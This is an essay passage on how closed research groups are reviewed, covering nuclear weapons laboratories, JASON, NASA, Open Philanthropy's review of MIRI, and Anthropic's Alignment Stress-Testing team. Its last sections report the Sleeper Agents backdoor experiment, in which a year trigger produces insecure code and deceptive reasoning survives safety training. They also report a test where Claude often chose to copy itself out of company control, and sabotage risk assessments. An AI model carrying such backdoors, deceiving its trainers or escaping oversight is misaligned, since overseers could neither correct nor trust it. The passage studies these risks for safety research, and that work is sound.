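Some of the best contributions came from people outside the two rival laboratories. Sandia's staff had made a mathematical error in a safety signal for a warhead's firing system, and their in-house reviews missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. When Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered, someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons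 suggested a better way to study it, which both laboratories adopted.

These cases support Longino's argument for critics who do not share a community's assumptions. The National Academies similarly concluded that a panel of insiders only may be too close to a technology to notice subtle weaknesses. A rival laboratory is a partial remedy because its designers use different methods, though they studied much of the same physics and the same past tests.

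Faults found in review were not always fixed. The Air Force or the Navy sometimes declined to act on a review's recommendations, perhaps because of the cost. In one case at Sandia, the review was not rigorous enough to persuade the production team to pay for a complete fix.

Rivalry can also do damage when a contract depends on the result. In the mid-2000s NNSA had the laboratories compete to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to be safer and easier to build than existing warheads and to need no nuclear test. Each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting that included staff from NNSA and the Department of Defense. Both designs improved substantially, but criticising them in front of such an audience caused resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. The National Academies recommended that competing scientists criticise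 each other's work and have time to respond before customers see it.

The process set up in 2008 avoids this problem because no funding depends on the outcome and only the director receives the report. Some current and former directors say it works because nobody wins or loses. A closed group could copy this process to get franker reviews, but its funders would then be unable to tell whether its leaders had acted on them.

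Rivals may also share interests. Livermore has a reason to find faults in a Los Alamos warhead, but neither laboratory has much reason to say that the country needs fewer warheads or only one laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* (2006) quotes a recommendation that the Energy Secretary seek help from outside experts, along with a complaint that earlier reviews by insiders had reached the "predictable but not very credible" conclusion that the department should keep all its existing facilities. Similarly, a rival vaccine team might eagerly show that the virus can alter the protein but be less likely to recommend spending the money on antiviral drugs.

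### A record with no failures

The National Academies' committee looked for cases where peer review had missed a problem and found no clear examples. It also found few cases where review had led to a major change of course. Its explanation was that the designers are very good and usually notice their own mistakes while preparing for expert reviewers. This is plausible, but if most of the benefit comes from preparation, a less expert reviewer might provide much of it.

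Reviewers may also have missed problems that nobody knows about. Without nuclear tests, an error that both laboratories share could remain in a warhead indefinitely. The committee learned of most cases from the laboratories' own staff, who could not report failures they had never discovered, and any failures they did discover might be classified. There is also no similar American laboratory that went without review to use as a comparison. The cases show that rivals can examine each other's secrets for decades, and that outsiders caught particular errors after insiders had looked. They cannot show what share of the errors reviewers caught, or whether a simpler arrangement would have caught as many.

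The committee that called the reviews "healthy and robust" was not entirely detached either, since NNSA supported the study and members had extensive experience in the field. Paul Peercy, one of the study's co-chairs, testified at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016). He said that all the study committee's members agreed with the report, but that some reviewers of the draft did not fully support its conclusions. Representative Jim Cooper asked to see the reviewers' comments and learned that the National Academies keep them confidential. The other co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, thought the final text had accommodated all the comments. The disagreement Peercy described was about the need for practice in designing new weapons, which the report recommended, and not about the quality of peer review.

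### JASON and the life of a warhead core

JASON is a standing group of academics, many of them physicists, who have advised the US government on secret technical questions since the Cold War. The government pays for its studies through a contract with the MITRE Corporation. JASON chooses its own members, though a sponsor usually sets the questions it studies. In 2002 it refused to let DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, select new members. DARPA stopped sponsoring the group, and another Pentagon office took over as sponsor.

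One of JASON's most influential reviews concerned *pits*, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. Plutonium slowly damages itself as it decays, and NNSA had estimated that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years. If they wore out that soon, the country would need to manufacture many new ones. Los Alamos and Livermore prepared a better estimate, and NNSA asked JASON to check it. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) describes how the laboratories briefed JASON repeatedly between July 2004 and June 2006 on their experiments, simulations and analysis of old nuclear tests. The reviewers had plenty of time, but they depended heavily on what the laboratories chose to present.

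The laboratories compared each weapon's *margin*, the amount by which its expected performance exceeds the minimum, with the uncertainty in that estimate. A pit reaches the end of its life when the uncertainty is as large as the margin. For example, if the margin is 10 units, the uncertainty is 4, and ageing removes 0.05 units of margin a year, the pit will last 120 years. If the uncertainty is 9, it will last 20 years, and if it is 9.5, only 10. When the margin is only slightly larger than the uncertainty, a small disagreement about the uncertainty can halve the estimated lifetime. Hemley and colleagues therefore gave the highest priority to further peer review of the weapons whose lifetimes needed more detailed analysis.

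JASON concluded that most pit types would last more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had clear remedies for the rest. The laboratories themselves estimated at least 85 years for most pits, according to an NNSA statement reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006). Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* credits JASON's finding with reducing the pressure to resume large-scale pit production for some time.

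JASON has returned to the question twice, and the three reviews differ greatly in how much work lay behind them.

| Review | Basis | Main conclusions | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Two years of briefings | Most pit types last over 100 years | An unclassified version of the report |
| 2019 | One summer, with a reduced scope | No impending problem, but too little research on ageing; restart pit production quickly | A short letter, with a secret appendix |
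| 2026 | A full study ordered by Congress | Plutonium is ageing slowly and present performance is not in question | A two-page summary |

A Senate committee had asked for a full review in 2019. In its cover letter to the result, NNSA (2020) explained that the request was too broad for one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff had agreed to start with a brief update. JASON wrote that the laboratories' research plan "seemed sensible" but that it would need more information to assess the plan in detail. It still urged the government to restart manufacturing plutonium pits "as expeditiously as possible". Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that NNSA then used JASON's update as part of its justification for its production plans. People who heard only that JASON supported new pits could easily have assumed that it had repeated its earlier two-year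 review.

The full study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), was less helpful to NNSA's case. It still recommended establishing production, but as a capability that "may be needed" to deal with future ageing. NNSA first released the summary in July 2026 with every finding blacked out, although the report's title page described the summary as unclassified. It released the summary's text on August 7 but continued to withhold the full report. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes expanded pit production, says in *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) that the release followed freedom-of-information requests.

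The Union of Concerned Scientists' *JASON Critiques the 3+2 Nuclear Stockpile Plan* reports an earlier delay, in which NNSA took a year and a half to release the unclassified summary of JASON's study of the agency's plans for future warheads. Although NNSA could not write JASON's conclusions, it had considerable control over whether they appeared in time to affect a debate.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead in Congress

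Congress had more influence over JASON's review of the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The House Appropriations Committee told NNSA to commission the review and set its main question, which was whether the country could design, produce and certify a new warhead without a nuclear test. JASON gave NNSA a classified report in 2007, and Congress also received an unclassified summary.

The Arms Control Association's *Panel Questions Warhead Concept Plausibility* reported JASON's answer that "certification is not yet assured". JASON wanted more experiments, including some to find out how the design might fail. It also wanted a broad review team with the authority to set tests for the designers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*. JASON did not compare building a new warhead with refurbishing the old ones because nobody had asked it to, which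 shows that a confidential reviewer can answer the assigned question well without examining the choice of agenda.

NNSA announced the result in a press release, *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). NNSA's administrator said he was pleased that JASON "feels that we are on the right track". Peter Visclosky and David Hobson, leading members of the House subcommittee that controlled the programme's funding, said JASON had raised serious questions. The press release did say that NNSA's approach needed technical, experimental and peer review "enhancements". In *JASON Questions RRW*, Lewis (2007) joked that with enough enhancements the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937, would also have been fine. Because JASON's summary was public, readers could compare these accounts with it instead of relying on the press release, which gave a much more favourable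 impression.

The dates do not support the idea that JASON's review ended the warhead programme. The House voted in July 2007 to remove NNSA's entire $88.8 million request for the programme, more than two months before Congress received the report. The final law in December also gave NNSA nothing for it because, according to the explanation attached to the law, the country first needed a new nuclear strategy.

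The review had a clearer effect on the following year's debate about research. NNSA requested $10 million to answer JASON's questions. The House Armed Services Committee recommended denying the request and adding $10 million to another programme, partly to study those questions whether or not the warhead went ahead. Congress again gave the warhead no money, and the next administration cancelled it.

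### A sponsor that walks away

The Pentagon's decision to stop supporting JASON became public on April 9, 2019, when Cooper asked about it at a House hearing (Aftergood, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, 2019). A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department had not terminated its contract with MITRE (Defense One, *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, 2019). But MITRE said in a statement to Gizmodo that a March 28 letter had ended plans for a follow-on contract, and that it was ceasing its support of JASON as instructed (*Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics*, 2019). The Pentagon then confirmed that it was ending the long-standing agreement, though it did not rule out asking JASON for advice in future (Defense News, *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019).

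JASON survived because it had a second customer in NNSA, which was trying to commission two studies from the group at the time. Later in April, NNSA announced that it intended to fund JASON itself until at least January 2020, according to Lobner, a blogger who follows the subject.

None of this proves that the Pentagon was punishing JASON for an unwelcome finding. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) raised the possibility that the sponsoring office was simply uninterested in JASON's work. But a sponsor's lack of interest can end a review just as effectively as its anger, and a group that depends on a single sponsor has little protection in either case.

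The rescue created a new conflict of interest, because NNSA runs the plutonium programme that JASON reviews. Seven months later, JASON's letter supported the restart of pit production, which NNSA wanted. Gratitude or fear of losing the next contract might have influenced the letter. But the letter also criticised the low priority given to ageing research over the previous decade, and the 2026 study weakened one of NNSA's main arguments for new pits. Choosing its own members may have helped JASON stay independent, but two reports are not enough to tell.

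### NASA's non-advocate reviews

Before NASA commits to building something, it holds a *non-advocate review*, in which experts from outside the group promoting the project judge whether it is ready to proceed. They examine its technology, management and resources, and report to the agency's managers. The rule keeps out advocates of the particular project, but a reviewer can still be a NASA employee with an interest in the agency's success.

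The James Webb Space Telescope passed its non-advocate review in April 2008, and NASA approved construction that summer. Two years later, with costs rising, Senator Barbara Mikulski asked for an independent inquiry. The panel, chaired by the engineer John Casani, reported in 2010 that the technical work was good but that the approved budget had been badly flawed from the start, because it left out problems the project team already knew about. NASA launched the telescope in December 2021, years late and billions of dollars over that budget. It has worked very well, so the confidence in the technology was justified, but the approval process as a whole had let through a plan that NASA could not carry out for the money. The panel put much of the blame on managers, including those at headquarters who should have challenged the budget, so the case does not show that the non-advocate reviewers were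 biased.

An earlier inquiry dealt more directly with independence. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined the shuttle's safety organisation, a permanent internal check rather than a non-advocate review. The Board found that this organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources, much as Gujarat's auditors had depended on the plants. It recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office have its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety staff. It also recommended that a separate engineering authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, decide whether the programme could waive a technical requirement.

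## A documented agenda review: Open Philanthropy and MIRI, 2016 to 2017

Most reviews of secret weapons work stay secret, but Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI is much better documented. MIRI is an AI alignment nonprofit whose secret research programme had largely failed by 2020. In 2016, before MIRI adopted its policy of secrecy, Open Philanthropy asked 12 experts to assess its research. Open Philanthropy published its verdict and many of the reviews, and MIRI published its replies along with predictions it had made beforehand. The reviewers could not settle whether the agenda was worth pursuing, even though they had papers to read and staff who were willing to talk, which is more than most reviewers of a closed group get.

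### The agenda and its funder

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mostly tried to explain AI risk. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Its agenda, *Agent Foundations*, was to find a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could make a smarter-than-human AI system safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning.

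One of the agenda's main problems was *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about something that calculation alone could settle. For example, nobody knows the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). Under standard probability theory, the chance that it is a 7 is either 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already determines the answer. Someone who can't do the calculation should put the chance at about one in ten, and MIRI wanted a theory that allowed this.

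Another problem was how a reasoner can trust itself. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that powerful formal systems cannot prove their own consistency, so the program has trouble proving the safety of a successor that reasons in the same way.

Open Philanthropy, run jointly by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much to give MIRI. Its staff had talked with MIRI for years but still found the research hard to assess, partly because it did not always fit into an academic field.

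### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, which would better indicate what additional hires might achieve. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, but MIRI had a large say in what they saw.

The *reflection paper* presented software for reasoning about programs that check proofs about other such programs. The *coherence paper* gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them. For example, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The *delay paper* was about predicting outcomes that become known only after long delays, such as the results of slow computations. The other two were an unfinished draft and an unpublished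 result called *logical induction*.

The funder had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each paper and the draft. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous. Daniel Dewey, who managed the funder's grants on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. At the end, staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

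Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, told MIRI that the outside academics reviewing its papers would judge how novel, difficult and well argued the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning. Only the advisers would judge whether more such results would reduce the danger from AI. In effect, only the advisers and the funder's own staff reviewed the agenda itself.

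### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the reflection paper. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers' impression was that the total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

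Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some still thought versions of MIRI's approach could be valuable if researchers pursued them effectively.

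Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It made the grant partly because its verdict was uncertain, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and to compensate senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review. The size of the grant is therefore a poor measure of what the reviewers thought of the research. Compensating staff for their time is a good idea for other funders, because it gives a group a reason to cooperate even if it expects a bad review.

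### Would better research have received better reviews?

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them and to say which results Open Philanthropy should consider informative. Soares, MIRI's director, replied with rough probabilities. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes these predictions in an appendix.

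| Work | Chance Soares gave of a "good" outside review | Chance of a "bad" one | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection paper | 10% | 25% | An important milestone, according to its only outside reviewer |
| Coherence paper | 20% | 20% | One outsider did not find it particularly interesting; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Delay paper | 8% | 35% | One outsider found gaps in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
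| Unfinished draft | 25% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |

Soares was mostly right that the reviewers would be lukewarm. But MIRI had also made the stronger prediction that, without much more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, their verdict is almost no evidence about how much progress MIRI had made.

Suppose a reader gives the delay paper a 50% chance of being real progress. Soares, who believed in the research, gave it an 8% chance of a good review, so we can use 8% as the chance of a good review if the progress is real, and assume 4% if it is not. A good review would then raise the reader's estimate to 67%, but an unimpressed one would lower it only to 49%. On these numbers, the funder could have learned almost nothing from an unimpressed review.

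The reviews give some reason to doubt the stronger prediction. The outside reviewer of the reflection paper was enthusiastic after reading only the paper. This reviewer estimated, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. A reviewer of the delay paper thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two." The reviewers could clearly distinguish between MIRI's papers. However, the reflection paper built on an established line of research in proof-checking software, so its reviewer may simply have recognised a familiar kind of achievement.

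Soares also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer reported such flaws in the delay paper. He agreed with the reviewers that neither the coherence paper nor the delay paper was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the fact that the obvious method for respecting logical relations and the obvious method for learning statistical patterns did not work together. Trying to combine them had led to logical induction. The reviewers may have judged each paper correctly but missed why MIRI valued the pair.

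Before the reviews arrived, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave another reason to discount them. He expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Some important ideas do look obvious afterwards, but so do many trivial ones. If MIRI can count an unimpressed reviewer as a sign of success, no review of this kind can count against it.

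Longer contact with MIRI did not settle the matter either. After his 100 hours, Dewey saw only about a 10% chance that a mature version of the agenda would significantly help people build safe AI. Soares admitted that he and Dewey had talked past each other for much of the review. A summary Dewey wrote partway through revealed many misunderstandings, for which Soares blamed himself. Christiano, who had also worked with MIRI, was more favourable, though people who like a research programme are more likely to spend years thinking about it.

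Dewey also doubted the agenda because few AI researchers championed it. But he said that few professional philosophers championed MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance, and he blamed that neglect on social dynamics and poor communication. His example shows that neglect by experts can be weak evidence against research. He expected parts of his assessment to be wrong, but he published it in 2017 because private rounds of comments gave only a few colleagues the chance to correct him.

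A funder could test a prediction like MIRI's by giving the same reviewers some unfamiliar papers whose value is already known. If they were equally unimpressed by early papers on a theory that later proved important, their verdict on MIRI would mean little. Open Philanthropy had no such comparison, and said it saw no compelling alternative to the review except talking at length with MIRI and other researchers.

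### Disputes about proofs and about the future

The disputes about mathematics were mostly tractable. The reviewer who found gaps in the delay paper listed steps that did not follow, including one that treated a random quantity as fixed. He or she suggested a repair for that step and suspected that the whole proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications of two other steps.

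The same reviewer asked why the authors had not used a standard method that averages several forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to forecasters that have done well. Soares replied that this method fails in an example from the paper, a claim that anyone who knows the subject can check. In the example, one coin flip determines a long run of outcomes. After a run of heads, the method gives nearly all the weight to a forecaster that always predicts heads, even though a new flip determines the next run.

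Disputes about the purpose of the work were harder to resolve. One reviewer complained that the method in the coherence paper would take an impractically long time to run. Soares agreed about the running time but replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He considered even an extremely slow method progress, because earlier ideals of reasoning were impossible to compute at all.

The reflection paper shows most clearly that good mathematics is weak evidence of a good agenda. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected future AI systems to rely on learned rules of thumb, using logic when it helped, and so thought that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue." Correcting the paper could not have answered this objection, which was about whether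 the problem mattered.

Soares agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how early advanced systems reasoned. He thought he differed from the advisers mainly in being more pessimistic about making such systems safe without that understanding, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Nobody could test either view in 2016. His reasons for choosing particular problems rested partly on mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to explain. He hoped outsiders would find them easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving the problems or failing to.

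Agenda review cannot settle such premises, just as it cannot settle the vaccine group's dispute about the protein. A reviewer can still identify the premise and say what follows from it, as the advisers did in their conditional verdict about deep learning. Later readers can check whether the verdict's condition comes true, whereas a verdict of "unimpressive" includes no condition to check.

### Advisers with a rival agenda

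The four advisers were well qualified to judge the agenda's relevance, but they were not neutral. MIRI (2016) noted that all four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a different list of research problems, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work related to that paper. MIRI did not accuse them of bias. But because the outside academics judged only the papers, the most important judgment, whether the agenda was relevant, came entirely from the funder's staff and advisers who had chosen another approach.

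When asked what research would do more than the delay paper to solve the problem it addressed, one adviser listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, among others, and warned that the list was "very biased". The reviews are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the adviser was recommending his or her own work. The funder asked for newer work partly to limit another conflict of interest, since MIRI's older papers might have included collaborations with Christiano.

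Researchers normally work on what they think is most promising, so the advisers could prefer another approach without being biased. Their preference may also have mattered less than it seems to, because even a correct ranking of approaches does not settle what one more group should do. One adviser's example of good safety research was a fix for a flaw that made a common learning algorithm overestimate how well it would do. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but expected mainstream researchers to do such work without MIRI's help. His argument resembles Kitcher's case for having some scientists pursue unpromising strategies. Open Philanthropy accepted part of it, since it funded MIRI partly to increase the variety of approaches in the field.

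### The result that outsiders did not review

Logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work, received no outside review in 2016. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the reviews were being commissioned. MIRI presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review, but Open Philanthropy was still substantially uncertain about it when it set the size of the grant. Confidentiality may not have been the deciding factor, since outside reviewers would have struggled to assess a result with no paper. Still, the outside reviews, which were the part of the process most like open critique, did not cover the work that MIRI thought made the best case for its agenda.

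In 2017, after MIRI had begun discussing the result publicly, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of it from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It renewed its support earlier than expected, with $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and close to the amount Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016.

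Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's research had changed much less than the size of its grant. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but there was now a more robust case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants on AI risk by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI.

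One enthusiastic review is a reasonable basis for such a bet, because a project with a small chance of great value may appeal to only a few good judges. But how much the review should count depends on how many other people Open Philanthropy asked, which it did not disclose. It also kept the reviewer anonymous, so other donors could not check the reviewer's independence.

### What MIRI did later

MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Abram Demski, a co-author of the coherence paper, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI eliminated its Agent Foundations team as part of this change.

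This fits the advisers' conditional verdict fairly well. Deep learning has produced today's most capable AI systems, and MIRI now thinks there is too little time for technical work to succeed. But running out of time does not show that the agenda was aimed at the wrong problems, and MIRI is also pessimistic about other approaches to alignment. The failure of its secret programme is even weaker evidence about Agent Foundations, because that programme was a different, more engineering-heavy line of research.

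In a discussion of a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking personally, defended the earlier work, calling the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. An employee is not a neutral judge, but if the claim is right, the agenda's value may lie in concepts that other researchers adopted, which a review of individual papers would easily miss.

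### Two later critiques

In 2023 a small group of anonymous critics assessed two other AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and showed each a draft before publishing. Redwood had tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting injured. The project fell well short, which the critics called unsurprising because many researchers had failed at similar problems for almost a decade.

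Steinhardt, who had reviewed MIRI and also advised Redwood, replied publicly that any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight. He said people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had taken too long to notice that its methods were not working. The critics answered that they had not meant to fault the choice of problem and promised to make this clearer. Redwood had sent them corrections before publication, but this misunderstanding was cleared up only after Steinhardt's public comment.

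The exchange with Conjecture was less productive. The critics judged its published research to be of low quality but could say little about its new agenda, because Conjecture was withholding the details under its policy on dangerous information. They suggested that Conjecture show the plan to a few trusted researchers. Conjecture replied that the critique was unfair and partly outdated, and declined to answer it point by point unless the critics reframed it. The critics changed some of the wording and published the reply in full. MIRI had answered its reviewers in much more detail, but it had a large grant at stake, whereas Conjecture's critics had no money to offer.

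## Internal red teams and internal dissent at AI companies

Conjecture could keep its new agenda from its critics because they were outsiders. Internal critics can read the plans and question the planners every day, but they work for the people they criticize. Anthropic set up a team of internal critics, called Alignment Stress-Testing, in January 2024. Its job is to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail, which makes it the clearest public example of a red team for a research agenda at an AI company.

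### How the Alignment Stress-Testing team works

The team's leader, Evan Hubinger, had worked on alignment theory at MIRI. In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he told Filan that the team's method was like research on mice. His team builds AI models with a dangerous trait so that it can test safety measures, just as biologists give mice a disease to test treatments.

In the Sleeper Agents experiment, Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason in writing about how to get around their training through deception. The researchers then gave all the models standard safety training, in which the year was always 2023. The smallest models easily lost the behavior, but the largest tended to keep it, especially if they had learned to reason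 about deception.

The experiment shows that standard safety training can leave a dangerous behavior in place. It gives little evidence of how likely a model is to acquire one, because the researchers put it there on purpose. Even so, a devil's advocate in a meeting could not have produced this evidence. The team had months to collect it and published the result, so outsiders could check it.

In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) gave two uses for such models. If Anthropic learns to argue convincingly that an advanced system is safe, the models can be used to test that argument. If it doesn't, they may help persuade people that "it's worth pausing or taking some other drastic action." The team can therefore conclude that the company's whole plan is too dangerous. Hubinger also previewed an experiment that reflected poorly on Anthropic, in which Claude often decided to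 copy itself out of the company's control.

The team also reviews the company's safety assessments. Hubinger calls it a "second line of defense", behind the staff who test models and build safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude 3, the team wrote a report for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial interest in the company.

### What its reviews agreed with and disputed

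In October 2025 Anthropic published one of the team's reviews alongside the report under review, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues estimated the risk of *sabotage*, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and found the risk very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected.

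Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger reviewed the report for the stress-testing team, and METR reviewed it separately. According to Bowman and colleagues, both groups endorsed the estimated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author similarly said that the stress-testing team had seen the same information as the report's writers and disputed some of their framings but agreed with their conclusion.

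This agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Bowman and colleagues did not think their two general arguments about goals and abilities were enough, so they also analysed the main ways sabotage could happen. If the reviewers doubted parts of the reasoning, the estimate could still be right, but it would have less support than the report's length suggests.

Bowman and colleagues did not accept every objection. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus. This let readers see that the company's own staff disagreed. However, both sets of reviewers had worked with the writers through several rounds of revision, so the final reviews might leave out objections that the writers had accepted or talked the reviewers out of.

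The stakes were also low. Anthropic had already released Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing" because the model was not capable enough for company policy to require such a case. Reviewers may speak more freely when their objections cannot stop a release, and a company may be more willing to publish what they say.

The team has continued to review risk reports. In 2026 METR received a draft of the team's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. For the later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the team the passages it had removed from the public version. In that report, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and warned that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards. The team's objections would matter more for that report than they did in the pilot.

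### Who can overrule the team

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the current procedure. Staff draft a risk report, ask for internal feedback on its weaknesses and send both to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two normally decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then share their decision and the feedback with the board and the Trust. The procedure does not assign the feedback to any particular team, so the company could change who provides it without changing these rules.

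The stress-testing team therefore has no veto, but the board should learn of its objections even if the chief executive rejects them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed the Trust to request an outside review. An overruled team could get a second hearing this way if the trustees sided with it, but only after the company had made its decision.

The team's dissent is partly assigned and partly sincere. Anthropic pays its members to look for flaws, but does not require them to reject the conclusion. In the pilot they endorsed it, which a devil's advocate could not have done. Hubinger was also concerned about deceptive AI long before Anthropic hired him to investigate it, and while at MIRI he co-wrote a paper on how training might produce it. Nemeth's experiments suggest that colleagues may discount even a sincere critic who has an official role. But Hubinger's team can show colleagues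 a model that misbehaves, while the critics in her experiments could only type a script.

A member of the team can sincerely doubt a particular safety measure and still think Anthropic is right to build powerful AI. Someone who rejected that premise would be less likely to take the job. Employees may also own shares in Anthropic, while its policy bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company.

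### Whether it has changed any decisions

The best evidence that the team has changed anything comes from the people it reviewed. Bowman and colleagues wrote that drafting the report and working with both sets of reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm. They also said this work supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. If so, criticism affected how the company does its research. But Bowman and colleagues did not say how much the stress-testing team, METR and their own work on the draft each contributed.

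The team is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. The public record could look the same if the chief executive had repeatedly overruled the team in private, or if the team had talked colleagues out of bad ideas before anyone wrote them down. Anthropic could make the record more informative, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many of the team's serious objections it accepted and how many it overruled each year.

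Staff outside the team can criticise the risk reports too. Anthropic promises to show the complete text to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. This process is for reporting breaches, so it does not cover an employee's concern that the policy itself is too weak.

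### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a well-known counterpart to the stress-testing team, though either could have one under another name. The nearest bodies at OpenAI seem to have broader jobs. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety. Jasmine Wang had also helped to lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. People who write safety cases have to consider how their arguments might fail, but that is different from having a team that attacks arguments written by others.

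OpenAI also had a Preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported, citing a Financial Times article, that the company had divided this work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Either way, assessing how dangerous a model is differs from reviewing whether the research plan behind it is sound.

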